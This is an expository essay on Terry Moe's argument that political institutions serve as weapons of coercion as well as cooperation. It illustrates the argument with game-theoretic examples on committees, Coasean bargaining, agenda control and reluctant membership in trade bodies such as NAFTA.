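# Terry Moe on political institutions as weapons of coercion

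## What cooperative theory of institutions was Moe criticising?

Terry M. Moe, an emeritus political scientist at Stanford University, has written mainly on the American presidency, public bureaucracy and the politics of schools. He has also long argued with fellow theorists about what political institutions are. A political institution is a body or set of rules that people make through politics, such as an agency, a court or a constitution. Moe made his case in two articles, "Political Institutions: The Neglected Side of the Story" (1990) and "Power and Political Institutions" (2005).

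In Moe's view, rational-choice theorists, who explain politics by the choices of people pursuing their own goals, tend to treat political institutions as voluntary arrangements that solve shared problems and leave everyone better off. He argued that many institutions instead help some people at the expense of others, because those who win political power can impose them on the losers. He also argued that winners who may one day lose office have reason to build institutions that their successors will find hard to undo.

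Moe criticised the theory as an insider. According to his Stanford University profile page, *Terry Moe*, he earned a first degree in economics in 1971 and a doctorate in political science in 1976, and joined Stanford in 1981. In 1984 he published "The New Economics of Organization", on the same body of economic theory whose political uses he would later criticise. He first presented the 1990 article at a Yale conference, where, as he recalled, he "didn't get a standing ovation". The article's opening page, as quoted in the archived student notes in Wikisum's *Moe*, says that political institutions "are also weapons of coercion and redistribution". He wrote "also" because he never denied that they do other things too.

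By 2005 Moe had a second worry. Other scholars had taken up the theme, including Jack Knight, whose 1992 book explained institutions mainly by conflicts over who gets what. Rational-choice scholars now mentioned power so often that Moe suspected most of them believed their theory already gave it as much weight as cooperation. He thought this belief was wrong, and that it was the bigger obstacle because it left them no reason to correct the theory.

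### The building blocks

Rational-choice institutionalism studies institutions as products of choices by people pursuing their own goals. The Harvard political scientist Kenneth Shepsle was one of its founders. Shepsle (2005), in *Rational Choice Institutionalism*, distinguished two views of institutions. In the first, an institution is a script given from outside, which fixes who the players are, what each may do and in what order, what each knows, and what result follows from their combined choices. In the second, the players make the rules themselves, and a rule lasts only as long as nobody able to upset it wants to. In his example, children adapt the rules of baseball to a field beside a creek, and the child who brought the bat can insist on a rule he prefers because he can take the bat home. The tradition therefore had room for unequal influence, but Moe questioned how large a part that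 influence played in its explanations.

Most of those explanations start from a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain by cooperating but each person has reason not to. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 and the other earns 3. Whatever the other does, each player does better by refusing to cooperate (3 beats 2, and 0 beats −1), so both refuse and earn 0.

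Repetition can change the result because, as Shepsle explains, players who meet again can make today's behaviour depend on what happened yesterday. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and never afterwards. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. Cooperating forever is then worth 2/(1 − δ), while defecting yields 3 once and nothing later. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means δ is at least 1/3. Players who care less than that about the future will defect unless some further arrangement leads them to cooperate.

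Economists explained such arrangements by transaction costs, which are the costs of finding, negotiating and enforcing an agreement. Ronald Coase had argued in 1937 that firms exist because using the market is costly, partly because buyers and sellers must discover the right prices. The main tenet of the approach that grew from his work, as Milgrom and Roberts (1990) put it, is that people tend to organise economic activity efficiently, to maximise the expected total wealth of the parties affected. Whether a transaction takes place inside a firm or across a market then depends on which costs less. The affected parties are usually easy to identify in a business deal, but much harder to identify when people are organising a government agency.

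In a principal-agent relation, one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act for him. Moe's example is an employer and a worker. The employer lacks the time and knowledge to do a job himself, and the worker wants to be paid, so both could gain. But the employer cannot see how honest or diligent an applicant is, and later he cannot see everything the worker does. Economists call these problems hidden information and hidden action. A bad worker can pass himself off as a good one, and a good worker has trouble proving he is good.

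Suppose a good worker is worth 100 a day to an employer and a bad one 40, and half the applicants are of each kind. An employer who cannot tell them apart will offer at most 70. A good worker who can earn 80 elsewhere will turn the job down, although any wage between 80 and 100 would have suited both of them. In simplified form, the firm is a set of rules, incentives and monitoring that solves this problem by reassuring the employer and rewarding the good worker. Both sides choose it because both gain, and economists use this shared gain to explain why the firm exists, takes the form it does and lasts.

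Moe points out that, on the theory's own terms, it is hard to say that the boss has power over the worker. The boss's authority is part of a deal that the worker accepted and profits from, and the worker could just as well have designed it. The worker's inside knowledge looks like power too, but it also makes the employer reluctant to hire him. In the theory, each apparent case of power is an obstacle that the two overcome together.

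### A turn away from power

Before the 1980s, a central puzzle for political scientists who used rational choice was the instability of majority voting. Three legislators and three bills are enough to produce it. Suppose the first legislator ranks the bills A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so every bill loses to another. Yet real legislatures are fairly stable. Shepsle and Barry Weingast, now at Stanford, argued that this is because legislatures vote within rules that limit which proposals reach the floor. In Weingast's own account, a critical feature of the models is how institutions assign authority over the agenda.

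Agenda control, the power to decide which options others may choose from, brings stability but also gives an advantage to whoever holds it. Whoever sets the order of votes among the three bills can pick the winner. Someone who wants C to pass can hold the vote between A and B first, then put the winner, A, against C. Moe notes that the classic studies of agenda control were about this advantage. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed how school boards used it to get their way with voters. William Niskanen did the same for government bureaus. In Miller and Moe's summary, these bureaus seek larger budgets rather than profits and have an effective monopoly over information when they deal with the legislature. A related literature on rent-seeking studied interest groups that lobby for tariffs, quotas and other favours at a cost to society as a whole. Tariffs and quotas are rules, so this was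 already a rough theory of institutions that benefit some people and harm others.

Then, over the 1980s, political scientists took up transaction costs, principal-agent theory and repeated games from the economics of the firm. They now asked how self-interested people manage to cooperate. Moe describes this as a shift in the centre of gravity. Scholars still discussed power, but they explained institutions by their benefits to the people who take part in them.

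### Congress on the model of the firm

Moe's main illustration is a theory of congressional committees. Weingast and Marshall (1988), in *The Industrial Organization of Congress*, set out to extend the theory of the firm to politics, and they listed Moe's 1984 article among the few earlier attempts. They assume that legislators want re-election and therefore seek benefits for the organised interests in their districts. They also assume that parties do not constrain individual members, which they defend as a fair description of the Congress of their day. Because a bill needs a majority and almost no interest has one behind it, members must trade support.

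Such trades are easy to break. Suppose one group of legislators wants dams and bridges, and another wants a regulatory agency that will serve its constituents for years. They agree to vote for each other's bills. Once the dams and bridges are built, the first group has what it wanted and can join a new majority to strip the agency of its powers. The second group can foresee this, so it values the deal less. If the agency is worth 10 to that group and voting for the dams and bridges leaves it worse off by 6, it will refuse the deal when it puts the chance of betrayal, before any benefit arrives, above 40 percent, even though both groups could have gained from the trade.

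Promises to repay a vote later in the session face a different problem. Bills and public opinion change between votes. A legislator who wants to back out can claim that his voters have turned against the measure, and only he can know whether this is true. Weingast and Marshall grant that repeated dealing helps keep members honest, but argue that it fails where people hold private information or cannot foresee every contingency. They add that an average of 10 percent of members leave each term.

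On their account, committees make the deals hold. Each committee has a fixed policy area and the sole right to bring proposals in that area to a vote, though a proposal still needs a majority to pass. Members keep their committee seats for as long as they are re-elected and wish to stay, but may not sell them. If the second group in the dam bargain controls the committee that oversees its agency, the dam builders can propose to gut the agency, and a majority of the chamber may agree, but the committee declines to bring the proposal to a vote. Legislators thus trade influence over policy areas instead of votes. Each gives up a say over other committees' subjects in return for a larger say over his own committee's.

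For this to work, members must end up on the committees they value most. New members request seats, and those who request the most popular committees risk landing on one that nobody wants, such as Post Office. This risk discourages them from requesting popular seats they don't especially value. New members got their first choice 94 percent of the time when that committee had fewer requests than vacancies, but 31 percent of the time when it had more than two requests per vacancy.

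Weingast and Marshall also gathered evidence on who sits on committees and what their districts receive. In 1978 members of the House Armed Services Committee averaged 76.8 on an interest group's index of support for a strong defence, compared with 59.1 for the rest of the House. In 1970 the government accepted 31 percent of applications for water and sewage grants from districts represented on the relevant appropriations subcommittee, 28 percent from those on the authorising committee, and 18 percent from districts on neither.

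These figures fit the theory but don't establish its central claim. Weingast and Marshall say that the figures are not a direct test against the rival idea of a simple market in votes. The figures also show only that committee members do well, which matters more for Moe's purposes. Explaining committees by mutual gain requires evidence that other legislators are better off than they would be without the system, and a comparison of grant rates cannot provide it. The theory also has a logical gap, which Weingast and Marshall acknowledge. A majority that wants to break a deal could first vote to abolish the committee's veto. They suggest that members hold back because the same rules protect bargains in many areas, but they leave a full answer to later work.

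### The general claim, and what Moe accepts in it

Scholars soon applied the same reasoning to bureaucracies, international organisations and democracy itself. To show how little the basic idea had changed, Moe quotes two of its leading figures. Shepsle wrote in 1986 that institutions "look like ex ante agreements about the structure of cooperation", meaning agreements made before people know exactly what they will need to cooperate on. Weingast, surveying the field in 2002, held that their essence "is to enforce mutually beneficial exchange and cooperation". Now Publishers still gives "structures of voluntary cooperation" as one of two meanings of political institutions in the stated aims of its *Journal of Political Institutions and Political Economy*.

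*The New Institutionalism*, an appraisal of the economic historian Douglass North's influence, also finds the emphasis lopsided. Its complaint is similar to Moe's: the field has yet to work out the full implications of its deepest insight, which concerns power.

Moe still accepts rational choice, and he accepts the cooperative theory within its proper range. He calls the research extraordinarily productive and thinks much of what it has found about political institutions is valid. When a legislature creates an agency, the legislators and interest groups behind it (the enacting coalition) face a real collective action problem, which they solve by striking a bargain that benefits them all. They must also offer terms that the agency's future staff will accept, since they can't force anyone to take the job. Moe treats both agreements as cooperative in Weingast and Marshall's sense, and he thinks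 the existing tools of rational choice can also analyse power. His objection concerns the people who must obey the agency even though they were never party to either agreement.

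## Why can winners impose political institutions on losers?

Suppose a group of established road hauliers persuades a majority of legislators to create an agency that licenses haulage firms, and the agency then grants few new licences. The hauliers can charge more, their customers pay more, and would-be competitors have to find other work. Neither the customers nor the competitors agreed to any of this. Moe's explanation of why it can happen anyway comes down to four steps:

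1. A coalition that wins enough support in the legislature, often a bare majority, gains the right to decide for everyone.
2. The law obliges the losers to accept that decision, and the state can punish them if they refuse.
3. The losers cannot leave at reasonable cost, because leaving usually means emigrating.
4. The winners therefore do not need the losers' consent, and so they need not make the losers better off.

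Moe stresses that winners can impose institutions on losers even when everyone strictly follows the democratic rules, and that the new agency may leave the losers worse off, "perhaps by a lot". He was blunter in his 1990 article, writing in a passage quoted on Wikisum that politics lets some people "legally force other people to accept outcomes they would never agree to voluntarily".

Winners can impose institutions on losers mainly because the losers can't leave. The good worker in the earlier example could refuse 70 because he could earn 80 elsewhere, so any deal he accepted would make him better off. If the law had required him to work for that employer, the employer could have paid him 70, or even 30.

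Moe allows that businesses can also put people in this position. Workers in a town with one large employer may have nowhere else to work, and customers of a monopoly may have nobody else to buy from. He drew a sharp contrast between business and politics to make a basic point, and he thinks a theory that took such cases seriously would be less rosy about firms too. But a legislature, unlike an ordinary firm, can order people who have never dealt with it to follow its rules.

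Leaving is also harder for some people than for others. A haulage company may be able to move its base to a neighbouring state, while one of its drivers, with a house and children at school, may not. Where losers can leave easily and take their taxes with them, winners have some reason to treat them better. Moe's argument should therefore apply more strongly to a national agency than to a town council, since it is easier to leave a town than a country.

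Compulsion also has drawbacks for the winners. Moe cites the political scientist Margaret Levi, who argued that rulers extract revenue most efficiently when people comply half-willingly, and that rulers may have to adopt institutions the public regards as legitimate to get such compliance. Winners may therefore soften their terms, but only as far as this benefits them. In Levi's account, rulers also cooperate with other elites to extract more from everyone else.

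### Why Moe chose ordinary agencies

Moe began with institutions that elected officials create under constitutional rules, where he thought the cooperative theory should have its greatest advantage. If winners impose institutions on losers even there, the theory has a general problem. Moe could have made his case more easily with conquerors or dictators, since few people would call their institutions voluntary.

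He also chose agencies because they make up most of government. Political scientists tend to study legislatures, presidents and courts, but citizens are more likely to deal with a licensing office or a tax authority. Moe adds that the same reasoning applies to the design of taxes, transfer payments and public programmes.

Agencies are a hard case for Moe because elections and legal rights restrain the winners. They are easier in one respect, because an ordinary law often needs only a majority. A coalition can therefore pass one while leaving many people out of the bargain. The more support a law requires, the more people the coalition has to satisfy. If every citizen had to consent, nobody would have to accept a loss, but any one citizen could block a law that everyone else wanted.

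### The two agreements behind an agency

Moe observes that the leading rational-choice theories of bureaucracy already include losers, although the theorists draw no conclusions from their presence. In 1987 Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast asked how an enacting coalition can get an agency to carry out the coalition's policies. They treated the coalition as the principal and the agency as its agent. They answered that the coalition writes rules, decision procedures and reporting requirements that constrain the agency's staff. The haulage law, for example, might require officials to consult existing licence-holders before granting a new licence, and to report each decision to a committee friendly to the hauliers.

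Murray Horn's 1995 book concentrated on the exchange between legislators and interest groups. The groups can offer campaign contributions and other resources in return for policies and agencies. But today's legislators cannot commit future ones to uphold the deal. If the hauliers expect the next legislature to abolish licensing, they will pay less for it now. In Horn's account, legislators therefore design agencies that have to serve the groups and that later politicians will find hard to redirect.

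Moe combined the two theories. As he reconstructs them, an agency is founded on two agreements, one between legislators and interest groups and the other between legislators and bureaucrats.

The legislators and groups in the coalition have to agree on what the agency will do and how it will work. Even after the law has passed, they have reason to distrust one another, because each has an incentive to push the agency away from the agreed policy, as McCubbins, Noll and Weingast pointed out in a 1989 article, *Political Control of Agencies*. A legislator might press the licensing office to favour a firm in his district. Since every member faces a similar temptation, all of them can gain from rules that limit what each may do. Accepting such rules is cooperation in the full sense of the theory, because the members restrain themselves as well as the agency.

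Moe counts the second agreement, with the agency's staff, as voluntary because existing officials can quit or transfer and outside candidates can decline to apply. He concedes that such an agreement may look odd in government, since legislators have the legal right to give the agency any structure they like.

That seems right for a new recruit with other offers. It is less clear for an official who has spent twenty years learning haulage regulation and has no comparable job to go to. A reorganisation could leave him worse off, but staying could still be better than resigning. His position then resembles that of a citizen who dislikes a law but would lose too much by emigrating.

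The two agreements depend on each other. The hauliers won't pay for an agency that nobody will staff, and officials can't take jobs that no law has created. Moe treats the pair as a "nexus of contracts", economists' phrase for a firm. In a firm, owners, managers and workers agree on rules for themselves, so it makes sense to ask whether they gain. The political counterpart of the firm includes the winning legislators and interest groups as well as the agency's bureaucrats.

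These are Moe's insiders, the parties to the agreement. Outsiders must obey the agency without having agreed to it. Some of them lose, such as a new haulier who cannot get a licence, but a resident who hates lorries may be glad to see fewer of them. Moe's argument requires only that some outsiders lose and that the insiders are free to ignore them.

The arrangement is therefore cooperative within the coalition but coercive towards outsiders. Moe thinks that the cooperation and the coercion help to explain each other. The winners can use public authority because they cooperated to get it, and they often cooperate because they want to use it. If the haulage agency could regulate only firms that volunteered, new firms would stay outside it and undercut the established hauliers. The established hauliers would then gain nothing from the agency and have no reason to pay legislators for it.

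Moe calls these models theories of cooperation that "talk the language of power". Scholars often describe them as studies of how legislatures control bureaucracies, but the legislators and officials in them agree to terms that suit both sides. The coercion Moe has in mind at this stage falls on people outside these agreements.

### Could the losers pay the winners to stop?

Economists have an answer to this, which they trace to a 1960 article by Ronald Coase. They argue that if people can bargain at no cost, they will settle on the arrangement with the largest total gain, whoever starts with the legal right to decide. Economists call this the Coase theorem, although Holcombe (2018) notes that Coase's article contains no theorems. Applied to politics, it implies that losers will pay winners to drop any rule that does more harm than good.

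Suppose the haulage rule gives the winners 10 and costs the losers 25, so society loses 15. The losers would pay up to 25 to stop the rule, and the winners would drop it for anything above 10. But arranging the payment costs 20, because somebody has to find the customers, agree how much each should contribute, collect the money and make sure the hauliers keep their word. Dropping the rule would gain the two sides only 15 between them, less than the 20 needed to arrange the payment, so they make no deal and the rule passes.

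Transaction costs are likely to be high when the losers are many and scattered. A loss of 25 million dollars spread over a million customers comes to 25 dollars each. Every customer would like the others to buy off the hauliers, and few will take the time to organise the group. The losers have a collective action problem of their own. Holcombe describes the same pattern in theories of interest-group politics, where some people gain by imposing costs on others who cannot bargain because transaction costs are high.

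Now suppose that bargaining is free. The two sides will strike a deal, and society will avoid the loss of 15. The losers will still be worse off than they were before anyone proposed the rule:

| Outcome | Winners | Losers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody proposes the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The rule passes | +10 | −25 | −15 |
| Losers pay 10 to stop it | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Losers pay 25 to stop it | +25 | −25 | 0 |

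The losers pay between 10 and the full amount the rule would have cost them, and the winners collect this payment merely for threatening to use public authority. Free bargaining could even encourage such threats. The winners might not otherwise propose a rule worth only 1 to them, but if it would cost the losers 25, threatening to impose it could bring the winners a payment of up to 25.

The opposite case is a rule that adds to society's wealth but hurts some people, as free trade can. If the rule gives the winners 25 and costs the losers 10, the winners could pay the losers 12 and still be 13 ahead. They may try this if they need the losers' votes, though they will face the same difficulties in arranging the payment. Moe quotes the economist Thrainn Eggertsson, who wrote that "seldom do winners voluntarily compensate the losers". If the winners already have enough votes, they have no reason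 to pay. Society is then 15 better off but the losers are 10 worse off, so winners may impose even an efficient institution on losers.

Moe also finds the objection at odds with the theory it defends. Rational-choice scholars explain committees and agencies by the high cost of reaching and enforcing agreements. They cannot then assume that these costs vanish when losers want to bargain with winners. This is a good argument against expecting bargaining to protect losers in general, but it does not show that bargaining always fails. A large, well-organised industry can negotiate over a bill more easily than a million customers can, so how well bargaining protects losers depends on who they are.

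Even when negotiating is easy, it may fail because nobody can enforce the result. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, Acemoglu (2003) gives this as the main reason to doubt that Coase's reasoning extends to politics. Two companies can rely on a contract because a court will enforce it, but no similar body has power over the people who control the state. A ruler who accepts money in return for lower taxes can raise them again the following year. The citizens might instead offer him a pension for giving up power, but they have little reason to keep paying it once he has gone. Because neither side can trust the other's promise, a society may keep an institution even though replacing it would create enough wealth to make everyone better off.

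In the haulage example, suppose the losers pay the winners 15 in advance to drop the rule. The winners can drop it and keep 15, or pass it anyway and have 25. Unless something stops them, they will pass it. The losers can foresee this, so they won't pay.

Repeated dealing can help, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the legislature must renew the rule every year, and the losers pay an amount t at the start of each year for as long as the winners keep their word. Let δ again be the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff, where each round is now a year. Winners who keep their word receive t every year, which is worth t/(1 − δ). Winners who cheat receive t once, plus 10 a year from the rule starting that same year, for a total of t + 10/(1 − δ). The winners do at least as well by keeping their word as long as t is at least 10/δ.

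If δ is 1/2, the losers must pay at least 20 a year, twice the lowest price if the bargain were enforceable. If δ is below 2/5, the price rises above 25 and the losers would rather put up with the rule. When the deal does work, the payments amount to tribute. Winners who may soon lose office have less reason to care about later payments, so such a deal would be harder to sustain in closely fought politics.

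Laboratory experiments give some support to both Coase and Acemoglu. For a doctoral thesis at the University of Bologna, Zhang gave pairs of players a contract that a change in circumstances had made wasteful. Nearly all the pairs tried to renegotiate, and most succeeded, whichever legal remedy the contract provided. However, conditions were ideal because the players had the same information and enforcing the remedy cost nothing.

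In *The Political Coase Theorem* (2014), Sebastian Galiani, Gustavo Torrens and Maria Lucia Yanguas varied how far players in an experiment could commit themselves. Groups did better when players had greater opportunities to commit, even when some players had more of these opportunities than others, and even when using them meant handing over political power. But only large improvements in the ability to commit made much difference. When that ability was weak, players cooperated more than the theory predicted.

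The results suggest that enforcement matters and that people sometimes reach deals that strictly self-interested players would not. They are less relevant to the difficulty Moe emphasised, because a few players in a laboratory know who the other parties are and what is at stake, whereas a million haulage customers would first have to find one another.

### Do the losers gain from the system as a whole?

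Another defence of the cooperative theory accepts that people lose from particular agencies but treats those losses as part of a larger bargain that benefits them overall. The customers who pay more for haulage because of one agency may win the next dispute, over food safety. On this view, they accept the democratic rules because they expect to do better under them than under another constitution or none. This is a version of the old idea that government rests on a social contract.

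Businesses use a similar arrangement, which the economist Oliver Williamson called a governance structure. It is a long-term contract in which the parties agree on procedures for settling disputes and adapting to change. For example, a manufacturer and its supplier might let an arbitrator set the price of parts each year. The supplier may dislike this year's price and still think the contract is worth having.

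Moe first replies that the supplier signed the contract and can end the relationship if it no longer benefits from it, whereas citizens signed nothing. Most were born under their political system, and they can't leave it without leaving the country. Moe argues that no real social contract explains the foundations of government, and cites the political theorist Russell Hardin in support.

This refutes the claim that the losers have agreed to their losses. It does not show that they are worse off under the system, since people can benefit from things they never agreed to, as children do from vaccination. A defender of the cooperative theory could stop describing the system as a contract and claim only that the losers gain more than they lose in the long run.

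Whether a group benefits overall from the democratic framework depends on how much it gains and loses from the agencies created within it. Suppose ten agencies affect a group. If it gains 10 from each of eight and loses 25 from each of the other two, it is 30 ahead. If it gains from only seven and loses from three, it is 5 behind. A minority that usually loses may never come out ahead. The answer also depends on what the framework is compared with. Almost any functioning government, including many dictatorships, looks beneficial compared with violent disorder, but a group that does better under its constitution than in a civil war might do better still under a fairer one. Moe flatly denies that the democratic framework benefits everyone, but he doesn't tally the gains and losses to prove it.

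Moe's other reply is that the social-contract argument addresses a different question. Rational-choice theorists set out to explain why agencies exist and why they take the forms they do. If their theory implies that institutions benefit everyone concerned, that should be true of agencies. The social-contract argument claims instead that the framework of democratic rules is cooperative. Even if it is, we would still not know why the haulage agency has to consult existing licence-holders before it admits a competitor. To explain that, we would have to look at who wrote the law and what they wanted from it.

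### How much depends on definitions?

After answering both objections, Moe concedes that whether a political institution is cooperative depends on what we mean by "institution" and which people we count. It is cooperative if we mean the agreement that created the haulage agency and count only the people who made that agreement. If we mean the agency with all its rules, and count everyone who must obey them, then winners have imposed it on losers. Moe calls these "matters of analytical choice". He accepts that his claim that political institutions are inherently coercive relied on the broader definitions, and that he had not said so. He says the rival claim is also correct on the narrower ones.

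Two parts of Moe's argument hold whichever definition we choose, so the dispute is not only about words. First, the customers lose 25 whether or not we count them among the relevant people. Second, the hauliers joined the coalition because the agency would let them charge customers more and keep competitors out. Even a scholar who cares only about cooperation among insiders has to mention the outsiders to explain why the insiders cooperated.

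The word "inherently" needs qualifying. Every law compels some people who did not agree to it, but compulsion need not leave them worse off. Suppose a town taxes a thousand households 10 each to build a flood barrier that saves each household 30. Residents who voted against the barrier still have to pay, but each ends up 20 ahead. If payment were voluntary, many would leave it to their neighbours, and the town might have no barrier. *The New Institutionalism* notes that earlier public-choice theorists separated a sphere of voluntary exchange, which created gains, from a sphere of coercion, in which the powerful took from everyone else. The flood barrier belongs to both, because residents are coerced and still gain. Moe himself notes that rational-choice theorists widely accept that people often need the state's coercive power to enforce their cooperative agreements.

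His four steps therefore establish that winners can leave losers worse off and that majority rule alone does not prevent it, but not how often this happens or how much the losers lose. To find that out, we would have to examine particular agencies and decide in each case what we should compare the losers' position with. For the haulage customers, the obvious comparison is with the open market that the licensing law ended.

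## How can the same choice be both voluntary and coerced?

An independent haulier who applies for a licence has chosen to do so rather than drive without one and risk a fine. An economist could describe this decision in the same way as his decision to buy a lorry. Moe accepts that description, but he also considers what the haulier could have done before the law passed, which was to drive without a licence and face no fine.

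Moe gives the example of a robber who says "your money or your life". The victim hands over his wallet. An economist might call this a voluntary exchange, because the victim would rather lose his money than his life and acts on that preference. Most people would object that the robber made him act against his will. The economist can answer that, once the robber had threatened him, the victim wanted to give up the wallet. Moe thinks neither side can win this argument, because it is about what we mean by "will".

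He suggests looking instead at the victim's choice set, the options open to him. In the original status quo, before the robber arrives, the victim has his wallet and nobody is threatening his life. The robber takes that option away, leaving the victim to choose between losing his money and losing his life. The victim sensibly gives up the money, which leaves him better off than if he had refused but worse off than if the robber had left him alone.

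Gary Miller, another political scientist, suggested to Moe that power could also mean the ability to change what people get if they refuse. You can normally refuse to give a stranger your wallet without being harmed, but a robber threatens to kill you if you refuse. Moe treats this ability as a type of agenda control. He thinks that most of the power he finds in political institutions works this way, because an enacting coalition takes the old status quo away from outsiders.

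### Keeping better options off the agenda

Agenda control can also protect the status quo. Suppose haulage customers would gain 8 from a bill to issue more licences, and 60 of 100 legislators would vote for it. A committee chairman friendly to the established hauliers refuses to schedule the vote. He takes nothing the customers already had, but they are 8 worse off than if the legislature had voted. The committee in the dam bargain used the same power to protect its agency.

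Moe takes this second kind of agenda control from Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who argued in 1962 that elites often keep their position by preventing contentious proposals from coming up. They were criticizing the pluralists, political scientists such as Robert Dahl who held that many groups shared power in America. Pluralists studied open disputes and recorded who won. One of them, Nelson Polsby, defended this method as the nearest thing to an experiment on who has power.

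In *Goodbye to Pluralism?*, Pierson (2015) argues that open disputes are a misleading sample because weak groups avoid fights they expect to lose. Suppose a campaign to change a rule would cost 5 and has a one-in-ten chance of winning a reform worth 30. The expected gain is only 3, so nobody campaigns, and a researcher who looks for conflict finds none. The disputes that do break out tend to be between evenly matched sides. Pierson uses this to reinterpret a study by Mark Smith, who found that American business, even when united, was not particularly likely to win on issues that reached the political agenda. Smith's result does not measure how often opponents of business gave up before raising an issue.

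The pluralists objected that nobody can study what nobody can see. The objection is serious because people may also stay quiet when they are content. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) added that Bachrach and Baratz had failed to separate deliberate but hidden control from a general bias in the way institutions handle disputes. Moe's analysis fits deliberate control better, because it requires someone who limits another person's options. In the haulage case, we can name the chairman, read the bill and estimate the vote. Pierson is more hopeful about finding such cases than the pluralists were, because researchers now know much more about which rules give which people control of an agenda. They have shown, for example, how party leaders in a legislature hold back bills that would split their party.

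### Joining a body one would rather not have

The political scientist Robert Keohane built an influential theory on roughly the idea that states, having no government above them, join international bodies only when they expect to gain. Gruber (1999), in *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, argued that developing countries often join trade agreements more defensively, because they do not want their neighbours to go ahead without them. He calls the neighbours' advantage "go-it-alone power".

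Suppose three states each get 5 under the status quo, and two of them can set up a new trade body. If the third state joins, the founders get 7 each and it gets 3. If it stays out, the founders get 6 each and it gets 1. The third state would prefer that the body did not exist, but once the founders have created it, the third state joins because 3 is better than 1. It ends up with 2 less than it had before.

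The third state cannot save the old arrangement by refusing to join, because the founders do better without the third state (6) than they did before (5). If they would get only 4 without it, they would have no reason to go ahead alone, and the third state could keep its 5 by making clear that it would never join. Go-it-alone power therefore belongs to states that can gain without the others. Moe's example is countries with large economies, whose trade decisions affect all their trading partners.

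Gruber describes this power as another form of agenda control, but unlike the robber, his founders may threaten nobody. He insists that no one bullied or coerced the Mexican and Canadian governments into the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), although both disliked it intensely. Moe expects people to disagree about whether to call such cases coercion, depending on how large the loss is and whether the founders intended it. He doesn't think the label matters much, as long as we can say that the third state is worse off and, ideally, by how much.

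Intention still matters for deciding whether anyone has exercised power. When a better café opens across the street, the owner of the old one also loses the status quo, but the new café's owner may not want anything from him. In Moe's account, one side removes the status quo to steer the other towards an option the first side prefers.

### Did Mexico, Italy and Britain lose?

Moe reports two of Gruber's cases. In NAFTA, which took effect in 1994, he lists the United States and Canada as moving first and Mexico as following. In the European Monetary System, which limited movements in exchange rates between its members, Germany and France moved first. Italy and Britain followed, although according to Gruber they would have preferred no such system.

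Canada's place in the first case is unclear, since Gruber himself groups it with Mexico as a reluctant member. The order of events may explain this. The United States and Canada made a trade deal in the late 1980s, and Mexico then asked the United States for a similar one. Canada could therefore have been a founder of the earlier agreement and a reluctant follower in the later one. Cameron, in *North American Free Trade, Public Goods, and Asymmetrical Bargaining*, also argues that Canadian politicians were reluctant to join the later one, because they expected neither large economic benefits nor more political influence from a three-way agreement.

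Mexico is harder to fit into Gruber's theory because its government seems to have wanted NAFTA rather than been coerced into it. Cameron writes that Mexico sought economic benefits from the agreement, and *A Recalculation of Interests*, a study of NAFTA and Mexican foreign policy, criticizes the usual story of American expansion for ignoring Mexico's part in starting the talks.

But this evidence is weaker than it seems. The third state in the example would also ask to join for an economic benefit, because joining raises its payoff from 1 to 3. To test Gruber's claim, we would need to know whether Mexico's leaders would have preferred that the United States and Canada had never made their deal. They may not have, because Mexico's government also wanted to make its market reforms hard to reverse, and a treaty with the United States could help with that. If they valued this enough, joining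 might have been better for them than the old status quo.

Moe warns that other scholars may reject Gruber's conclusions about these cases, because it is hard to calculate what each country expected to gain in circumstances that never arose. Historians know that Italy and Britain joined, but can't observe a Europe in which Germany and France left exchange rates alone. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, a review of Gruber's book, Rosecrance praised the book's insight into why states join international institutions but disputed its explanation of why those institutions have become stronger and more numerous. The example with three states shows that go-it-alone power is possible, but we need evidence from many institutions to know whether it is common.

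### Does the theory need to change?

In notes on Wikisum, a student objects that ordinary models of voluntary choice can already describe the robber and his victim, and so sees no reason to change them. The student can't see what Moe wants from his colleagues beyond admitting that politics has losers.

Moe agrees that the existing models are enough, and says that progress requires "little more than a new mind-set". He complains that scholars look at the options people have now and forget the ones that somebody took away. He quotes the Rational Design Project, a group of researchers on international institutions, who assume that states abandon an institution unless they gain from it in the long run. The third state in the example never leaves, because it would get only 1 outside. Yet it gets 2 less every year than it did before the founders acted. Staying shows that a state prefers membership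 to leaving on its own, but it doesn't show that the state has benefited from the institution.

The comparison with the old status quo can also change our predictions. Suppose two members each get 3 inside a body and would each get 1 outside it. Before the body existed, one got 5 and the other got 2. Neither will leave alone, so a model that includes only staying and leaving would not distinguish them. But if the members vote on whether to dissolve the body and restore the old arrangement, the first will vote to dissolve it and the second to keep it.

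Gruber later used similar reasoning to explain a puzzle about the European Monetary System. Its rules let members reset their exchange rates, although this seemed to make it easier for them to escape their commitments. The standard explanation is that the founders could not foresee every circumstance. Gruber (2005), in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, proposes that founders may leave terms loose so that the losers have less reason to attack the whole arrangement. Suppose our third state could restore the old status quo through a campaign that takes effort worth 1.5. It would gain 2, so the campaign is worthwhile. If the founders give up some of their own benefits and let it adjust the terms until membership is worth 4, it would gain only 1, which is less than the effort is worth, so it would leave the body alone.

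Moe does think the existing tools are still poor at analysing change over time, so they may miss some of the ways power works.

### Which comparison counts?

Whether the third state has gained or lost depends on what we compare its position with. Suppose its exports were already declining, so it would soon have got only 2 even if the founders had done nothing. Suppose also that it favoured a rival agreement worth 6, which the founders kept off the agenda. Membership is worth 3 in every row below.

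| Compared with | What the state would get | Effect of joining |
|---|---|---|
| Staying out of the new body | 1 | +2 |
| The old status quo | 5 | −2 |
| The future without the new body | 2 | +1 |
| The rival agreement | 6 | −3 |

Moe regards such descriptions as equally valid, provided that we say which comparison we are making, but they are useful for different purposes. The first explains why the state joined. To measure how much harm the founders did, we should compare the result with what would have happened without the new body, because the founders did not cause the decline in exports. The robber example hides this difficulty, since the victim would presumably have kept his wallet if he had not been robbed. In real politics, the old status quo would rarely have stayed the same, which is one reason losses such as Mexico's are hard to measure.

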